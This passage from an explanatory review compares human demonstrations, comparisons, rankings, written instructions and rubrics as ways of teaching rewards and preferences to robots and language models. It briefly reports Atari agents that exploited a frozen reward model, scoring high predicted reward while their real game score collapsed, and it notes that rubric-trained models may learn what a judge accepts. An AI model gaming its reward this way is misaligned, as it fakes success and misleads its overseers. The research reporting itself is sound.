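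Adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Annotators made about 750 comparisons an hour, so the full set of 6,800 took about nine hours. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which require a lot of exploration, the agent made no progress with nine hours of comparisons alone. The demonstrations that made progress possible lasted about 20 minutes and 12 minutes, by calculation, excluding the time it took the tester to become an expert.

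This isn't quite evidence that demonstrations convey a reward better, because much of their benefit came from taking the agent to parts of the game it would never have found by itself. The annotator had nothing worth comparing until the agent got there.

Comparisons helped the agent most where the expert was weak. The expert lost at *Pong* by 8 points on average, but the agent learned to win by 19. In *Enduro*, a driving game, the expert averaged 641 points. The agent scored about 1,600 without the demonstrations and about 1,200 with them.

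Most of these comparisons came from a program with access to the game's score. Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three, partly because they tried to teach. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, and it got stuck repeating fruitless movements. Ibarz and colleagues' learner took every answer literally, so it was misled by answers meant to teach, although literal learners in the coloured-tile experiment had gained from demonstrations meant to teach.

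A single comparison also doesn't show how much better one option is. When a clip worth 10 points loses, the learner gets the same answer whether the winning clip was worth 11 or 100. It can tell these cases apart only through further comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

Comparisons have the advantage that a person can keep making them as the agent changes. Ibarz and colleagues stopped the comparisons and trained a new agent on the finished reward model. In three games, the agent found ways to earn a high predicted reward while its real score collapsed. When comparisons continued, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared.

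### Ranking poor demonstrations

A demonstrator who performs badly can still teach by ranking her attempts. Suppose the owner clumsily demonstrates three six-step walks, which cross three, two and one squares of rug. A learner that matches her average feature counts will cross two. If she ranks the walks from worst to best, the learner can infer that less rug is better and avoid it altogether, even though she never did.

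*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a method called T-REX. It trains a neural network to give each trajectory a higher total reward than those ranked below it, using the exponential rule for comparisons. Ordinary IRL finds a reward that justifies the demonstrations, so a poor demonstrator leads to a poor learner, whereas T-REX finds a reward that explains their order. A ranking also rules out the constant reward, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations.

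Brown and colleagues got demonstrations of varying quality by training simulated walking robots and saving the policy every five training steps. T-REX then learned from only the worst trajectories, sometimes as few as nine. It cut the ranked trajectories into short pieces and compared 5,000 random pairs. Across these tasks and several Atari games, T-REX's policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

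In the walking tests, the ranking came from the true reward, whereas a person's ranking would contain mistakes. Brown and colleagues report that the method tolerates a good deal of noise. More basically, the method assumes that more of whatever made the better attempts better will bring further improvement. This is reasonable for running speed, but if somebody ranks tea at 70°C above tea at 60°C and 50°C, a learner that continues the trend may serve boiling tea.

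### How reliable is the person?

The usual advice to start with demonstrations depends on the demonstrations being fairly good. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulated grids that demonstrations were the most informative signal when the person was highly rational. Comparisons were more informative when she was very noisy, even if she was equally noisy at both.

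The reason is that a demonstrator has many more ways to do something uninformative. Suppose the owner could carry her cup to any of 20 places, and the robot knows that she wants it in one of four. The right place is worth 1 to her and the others nothing. She either demonstrates or chooses between two of the four (arithmetic):

| λ | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
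| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |

At λ = 1, she takes the cup to one of the 16 irrelevant places about three quarters of the time, and the robot learns nothing from those demonstrations. The comparison avoids this problem because it leaves those places out.

The robot therefore needs a good estimate of λ for each signal to interpret her choices and decide what to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating λ does much more harm than underestimating it. If a careful owner slips onto the rug once, a tea robot that assumes λ = 1 lowers its probability that she is careful from 50% to 23%, while one that assumes λ = 5 lowers it to 0.7% (calculated for this example). Setting λ too low mostly just slows learning.

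Ghosal and colleagues estimated λ by giving people a known reward and observing how well they followed it. In a study with seven people, using these estimates improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, most of all when it could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The estimates made no difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. But the researchers had deliberately made demonstrating hard by adding slippery controls, so the study doesn't show that people usually demonstrate less reliably than they compare. They also left for future work how long each demonstration or comparison takes.

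These results are compatible with Bıyık and colleagues' argument about order. If a designer plans to use both signals, an early demonstration can improve the later questions. Whether to ask for a demonstration depends on how well the person can perform the task and how long the demonstration takes.

### Combining signals

When the signals are independent, the robot can multiply their probabilities, each calculated with its own λ. If the tea robot's owner demonstrates one detour and then chooses the detour in a comparison, the robot's confidence that she is careful rises to 97% by this calculation. The robot would be overconfident if she gave that answer only to be consistent with her demonstration.

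One type of signal can also rule out bad rewards that another leaves open. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer's stated reward worked in two training environments, but many rewards consistent with it led to bad behavior in two others. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison eliminated all the rewards that failed in any of the four environments.

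Even the owner's choice of signal can be informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have nudged it, she probably thought that no small change to its route would have been enough.

### Showing or telling

Instructions can be more precise than demonstrations, but they depend on the teacher and learner seeing the same things. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested this with 164 pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a character around a screen and collect objects, whose values depended on their colour and shape. The teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers played the same level while the learner watched, and others sent written messages. In half of the conditions, the teacher could also see the colours and shapes.

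| Teaching | Learner's mean score when the teacher saw colours and shapes | When the teacher didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes were apparently worthless. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was no help in the next round. Their demonstrations were no less effective, because learners could interpret them using what they saw themselves. In the case of the robot without a rug sensor, the learner was the one that couldn't detect the relevant feature, so telling it to avoid the rug would have failed too.

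When the teacher and learner could both see the objects' colours and shapes, messages conveyed a finer distinction than demonstrations did. The most valuable objects were circles of one particular colour, such as pink. Only learners who received messages from teachers who could see both features weighted this combination correctly. Those who watched demonstrations learned that circles in general were good, because a teacher who picks up every nearby circle doesn't show which one earned the most. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then using language to correct the details.

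The demonstrators' own scores didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object to show what it was worth, but most of them played as well as possible. The comparison is therefore between messages and mostly expert demonstrations, and gives little evidence of what demonstrations designed to teach could achieve. A demonstration also lasted eight seconds, while a teacher could spend as long as she liked on a message, so demonstrations may have taught more per minute even where the scores were equal.

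## What has training language models on expert demonstrations shown?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. After training on a huge collection of text, it can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers to sample requests, or to edit a model's drafts into good answers. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce these answers by reducing

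loss = −[sum of ln P(token | the request and the earlier tokens)]

This is behavioural cloning, so nobody infers a reward.

Each example gives the model one acceptable answer. It doesn't show which other answers would have been acceptable, or how bad the unacceptable ones are. Suppose a user asks for an email declining an invitation, and a hired writer supplies reply A. Reply B would have been just as good, and reply C is insulting. Two models could respond like this:

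| Reply | Worth to the user | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the writer demonstrated | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| B, equally good | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| C, insulting | −5 | 0% | 60% |

The loss on this example is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, for both models, but the first model's answers are worth 1 to the user on average and the second's are worth −2.6. If writers answered the same request many times, the second model's loss would rise, because some answers would be B and none would be C. With only one written answer, the model has to learn to avoid C from its earlier training or from answers to other requests.

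A written answer can teach a skill, a preference or both. Here a *skill* is the ability to meet a standard that people already agree on, such as solving an equation correctly. A *preference* is what a particular person or group wants when several answers would meet that standard, such as signing an email "Cheers" rather than "Kind regards".

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT models made the combination of demonstrations and comparisons well known. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. For each of about 33,000 requests, the contractors also ranked between four and nine answers written by models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking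 of nine contains 36, so the total is between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, to predict these rankings. They then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

On requests from new customers, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time. Adding comparisons therefore helped a great deal, but we can't conclude that comparisons teach more than demonstrations, because InstructGPT was trained on both and used far more of the contractors' work.

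Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the demonstration-only model to keep, so that model did not depend on demonstrations alone. After one pass through the demonstrations, further training made it worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people liked its answers better. Accurate imitation was therefore not a reliable measure of how good the answers were.

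The gain reflects both skill and preference, since judges can prefer an answer because it follows the instructions or because they like its tone. The preferences were those of contractors, who had to guess what each customer wanted. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the model could do little better without learning about individual people.

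*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's developers got better results when they set aside millions of examples from outside sources and used a smaller, higher-quality set. They stopped collecting written examples at 27,540. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the annotators' own, so they shifted annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. They eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 50 for every written example.

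The developers give two reasons why copying falls short. A model that copies many writers also learns from their worst work, and its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People can still recognise a better answer than they could write. This explanation is the developers' interpretation, not the result of a controlled test, and 180 examples is a small sample. The cap also concerns writing skill, and an annotator who writes worse than the model may still be the only person who knows what she wants it to write.

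Meta's annotators also marked how much better the preferred answer was, which a demonstration can't show. The helpfulness reward model was most accurate where a mistake would matter most. It picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs where the annotator had called that answer "significantly better", but in only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure.

### When judging is easier than writing

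A developer can use comparisons to adjust a language model directly, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does. Training a reward model first, and then training the language model to score well on it, adds no new human judgments, so it is puzzling that this helps at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods produce the same model under ideal conditions, including that the language model and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards.

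The researchers then compared the routes in an experiment on summarising online posts. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons and DPO algorithm. For the indirect route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the results. The indirect route did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them.

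Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before proposing their own:

| Possible reason for the advantage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Practising on the model's own answers is valuable in itself | The labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new information about people |
| Direct training drifts too far from the original model | The gap remained when both routes had the same penalty for drifting |
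| Extra examples make it easier to find a good solution | Nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Practice against a reward model still helped when all the summaries came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

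They don't claim to have ruled these out completely, only that none of them accounts for the whole gap.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The tea robot shows why this could matter. Suppose its house has 20 squares with four possible moves on each, which gives 4²⁰, or about a trillion, policies. If only the rug penalty is unknown and it can take ten values, the robot needs to consider at most ten policies, one for each value. Under a standard bound, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 40 bits for the policies and about 3.3 bits for the rewards.

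A reward model for language usually has as many parameters as the model it trains, so this count doesn't apply directly. But Swamy and colleagues suggest that training tends to find simple functions when they fit the data. In their experiment, a much smaller reward model picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the model that wrote them, and a much larger one did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

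If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the model only had to write two-word summaries, and the indirect route gained at most about one percentage point. The second replaced people's preferences with a score for how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary, and the indirect route gained nothing. To judge by that rule, the reward model would in effect have to encode the human summary for each post, and a model that encoded it could simply write it out.

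Both results fit the prediction, but neither is decisive. The first could also arise because two-word summaries leave less room for improvement by any method. Most theories would predict the second, since a reward model that can't infer the hidden summary will give unreliable scores. The account also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to teach a model to write directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no narrowing and infer that they had too little data, which may be true but is hard to test.

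If Swamy and colleagues are right, a written demonstration has to convey both the preference and the skill, while comparisons only have to convey the preference because the model acquires the skill through practice. However, their experiments used the same comparisons in two ways and didn't test comparisons against demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to demonstrations by analogy.

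### Does a copied skill transfer?

Researchers have also tested whether models can apply what they learn from demonstrations to new kinds of problem. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which models copy solutions, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which they practise for a reward. They summed up their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they used an arithmetic card game and navigation tasks, and the SFT models did badly when the problems changed, while the RL models adapted better. *Reasoning Before Translation* also finds an advantage for RL in legal translation, and cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which RL was 8 points more accurate than SFT on unfamiliar data.

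Some comparisons between SFT and RL were uneven. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long written-out reasoning, and that another influential study trained only briefly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) claims that ordinary SFT, given suitable data, can match or beat RL. It adds that RL often stalls on hard problems unless the model has first learned from strong demonstrations, as Ibarz and colleagues also found with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

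Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether the amount of data explains the difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and gave it twelve kinds of test outside maths. RL, which rewarded correct final answers, raised the model's average on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in maths but worse on the other tests.

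But the RL model had learned from eight attempts at each problem. Hou and colleagues gave SFT more and more of the same material:

| Solutions that SFT copied | Performance outside maths compared with RL |
|---|---|
| About 15,000, one correct solution per problem | Worse |
| About 39,000, as many correct solutions as RL had found | Slightly worse |
| About 138,000, including 98,000 with wrong answers | About equal or better |

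Hou and colleagues suggest that copying wrong answers helps because many of these solutions contain correct steps before the mistake. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and that the model then used these methods on other tasks. One expert solution per problem, even a perfect one, may therefore leave out much of what the model needs.

A model learned more about problems outside maths from the solutions of a copy of itself that had been improved through RL than from those of a stronger model. The demonstrator's skill was therefore not the most important factor either. The best small dataset took 70% of its solutions from the improved copy and 30% from the stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% from the improved copy, and SFT on it beat RL. Similarly, in the grid experiments by Tschiatschek and colleagues, a teacher did better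 by demonstrating something the learner could do.

These results weaken the slogan, but they don't show that demonstrations can replace a reward. A model already trained with RL wrote most of the best dataset, and an automatic check of the final answers separated the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. Part of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On one multiple-choice test, the model trained to copy the stronger model scored 1.1 and the RL model scored 45.7. Most questions have ten options, so 1.1 is far worse than guessing, and the model probably didn't give its answers in the expected format. This test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference in the twelve-test average (44.6 / 12).

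Maths problems, card games and multiple-choice questions have right answers, so these studies test skill rather than preferences. The demonstrators in Hou and colleagues' study were language models. Using models as demonstrators works when a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a stronger model has written the email a particular person wanted.

### Inferring a reward from written answers

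Developers can also infer a reward from experts' written answers, as IRL does. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a method that trains two models with RL. One reasons about a question and writes an answer. The other, the *critic*, is given that answer and an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The first model receives a reward when its answer passes for the expert's. The method needs no program to check answers and no human comparisons. The paper also describes earlier work by Sun and van der Schaar, who trained a classifier on demonstrations in a similar way and used it to choose the best of several answers.

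The critic learns whatever distinguishes the expert's answers from the writer's, which may not be what makes the expert's better. If experts write shorter answers, it may learn to reward brevity. And if the writer's answers became truly indistinguishable from the expert's, the critic could do no better than chance, and its scores would no longer measure quality. Training would then have produced a writer with the expert's skill but no usable account of the expert's preferences.

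Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for the individual steps of an expert's written reasoning. They make the usual argument against copying experts, that the learner is fragile once it strays from the examples. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language, since a model normally can't take back words it has written. The argument may apply better to long reasoning, where a model can notice an error and write a correction.

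A reward inside a neural network is hard for a person to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as code and revise it until it explains the expert's behaviour. The paper reports accurate rewards on simulated robots, a grid world with instructions, and tasks on Android phones. If the code gave points for crossing the rug, a programmer could find the line and delete it. It would still be hard to notice a line that fits every demonstration but rewards the wrong behaviour in another house.

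All three methods were built to teach skills. Most people would agree on what counts as success in the reasoning and phone tasks, so doing well on them is not evidence that a model can learn what one person wants.

### One person's preferences from a few emails

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that adapts a model to one person using fewer than ten examples of her writing. After brief supervised fine-tuning on the examples, the model writes its own answers to the same requests. DITTO ranks her example above each of these answers, on the assumption that she would prefer her own writing. With seven examples and ten model answers for each, a single round would produce 70 comparisons without asking her anything.

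After training on these comparisons, the improved model writes new drafts, and DITTO ranks them all:

her examples ≥ latest drafts ≥ earlier drafts ≥ first drafts

In each batch of training data, 70% of the pairs set her examples against the latest drafts, 20% set them against older drafts, and 10% compare newer drafts with older ones. DITTO uses DPO, so it never trains a separate reward model, but one can read a reward from the result:

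reward of an answer = α × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the request

Here the old probability comes from the model after the initial SFT. If α is 1, an answer that has become 7.4 times as likely has a reward 2 higher than one whose probability hasn't changed.

It is not obvious why this should beat SFT. Probabilities add up to 1, so when SFT raises the probability of the author's examples, it already lowers the probability of everything else. SPIN is a similar method that also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own answers, and Swamy and colleagues prove that for one simplified version of it, the average training step is exactly the same as in SFT. Any advantage must therefore come from the details of the method. Shaikh and colleagues compared several variants, using GPT-4 to judge which texts sounded more like the author. The full method won 70.1% of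 its comparisons. The win rate fell to 57.3% when the model wrote all its drafts at the start, and to 45.8% when each round measured change from the previous round instead of from the original SFT model.

The main test of how well DITTO imitates an author used writing by 20 authors, with seven examples from each. DITTO's win rates against the other methods averaged 71.7% on emails and blog posts and 82.5% on news articles, compared with 56.8% and 73.9% for supervised fine-tuning. But sounding like an author is not quite the same as writing what the author would like to read, since people may well want an assistant that writes better than they do.

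A study with 16 people measured preferences more directly. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking a supervisor for feedback, and wrote two examples for each of two tasks. They then compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had written them:

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, trained on four examples | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same examples | 55.5% |
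| GPT-4, with the examples in its instructions | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with instructions the participant wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with only the task | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant, which is evidence that a few demonstrations can convey a preference. The emails differed mostly in style, since GPT-4 could already write a competent one. Many participants were PhD students who knew how to instruct language models, yet their instructions did no better than their examples. Like Abbeel and Ng's drivers, they could apparently show what they wanted more easily than describe it.

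Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft of an email, and they often changed nearly half of it. An edited draft gives more information about a person's preferences than an answer written from scratch, because comparing the draft with the finished email also shows what the person rejected.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested demonstrations against real comparisons. One of them wrote four examples and then judged 500 pairs of the model's drafts. Training on the 500 judgments worked less well than using DITTO with the four examples, even when the drafts came from a model already fine-tuned on those examples. When the drafts came from the original model, the judgments hardly helped, presumably because neither draft in a pair was close to what the author wanted. This fits the earlier finding that demonstrations are most useful to a learner that knows very little. However, the data came from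 one person, who judged the drafts with the ideal examples in mind, which favoured demonstrations.

Some models adapted with DITTO lost other abilities, and one replied to requests for a program with "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by using the adapted model only for the tasks it had learned. After the first three or four examples, each additional one brought less improvement.

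DITTO depends on the person's examples being better than the model's drafts. If she would prefer 30% of the drafts to her own hurried email, then 30% of the comparisons with her email are wrong, and they train the model to make the same compromises she did. As models improve, their drafts will more often be better than her writing in grammar and clear structure. Her choices about what to say and how warmly to say it would still be useful evidence of what she wants, but DITTO can't separate them from her clumsy sentences.

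### Writing criteria instead of answers

An expert can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. If a user describes chest pain, a doctor could write a good reply, or a rubric that gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about allergies before suggesting a drug, and −10 for recommending that the user wait until morning. A language model then checks an answer against the rubric, and the total is the reward for RL.

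SFT gives every token the same weight in the loss, so it does not convey that "call an ambulance" matters more than the friendly sentence before it. The rubric states this difference and also penalises an answer that no good doctor would demonstrate. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the rubric is a stated reward, so it can be incomplete.

Experts' criteria can be efficient training data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 expert-prepared examples raised a model's score by 8.4 percentage points on a separate test of following complicated instructions. This result concerns a skill, since an answer either obeys an instruction or doesn't. The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that accuracy differed by about 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applied both. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that on medical questions,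 generated rubrics may capture the general intent but miss the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones.

Generated rubrics can still be useful for training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), human-written rubrics led to better models than generated ones on seven of nine measures. The best results came from adding new criteria during training, found by comparing pairs of answers. A fixed list can't cover every mistake a model might make as it changes, so these additions serve the same purpose as the continued comparisons in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments.

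*Rubricon* (2026) refines generated rubrics and uses them to train a model on 1,204 medical requests. On 500 other requests, graded with expert-written rubrics, the model scored higher than one trained with the best competing set of generated rubrics. The same judge model applied the rubrics in training and in the test, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts.

Demonstrations and criteria can also be used together. *APTER* (2026) builds rubrics from a catalogue of criteria that experts in a field have agreed on, and uses the rubrics both as a reward for RL and to guide SFT. *Writer-R1* (2026) tested adding criteria to SFT on demonstrations written by another language model. The task was open-ended writing, where preference matters more. The model's overall score was 0.091 higher than with SFT alone when the criteria were built inductively, but 0.006 lower when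 they were built another way. The criteria also affected which demonstrations the model learned from, so the gain can't be credited to the criteria alone.

None of these figures compares an hour spent writing criteria with an hour spent writing answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) says that even criteria and preferences have been hard to compare, because researchers rarely had both from the same experts on the same tasks, and it supplies a dataset that has both. A fair test of demonstrations would need those experts to write answers as well, and would need a record of how long each kind of work took. It would also have to include requests where competent experts want different things. When a question has one correct treatment, a good rubric and a good answer may teach the model the same skill, so comparing them would reveal little about which better conveys what a person prefers.
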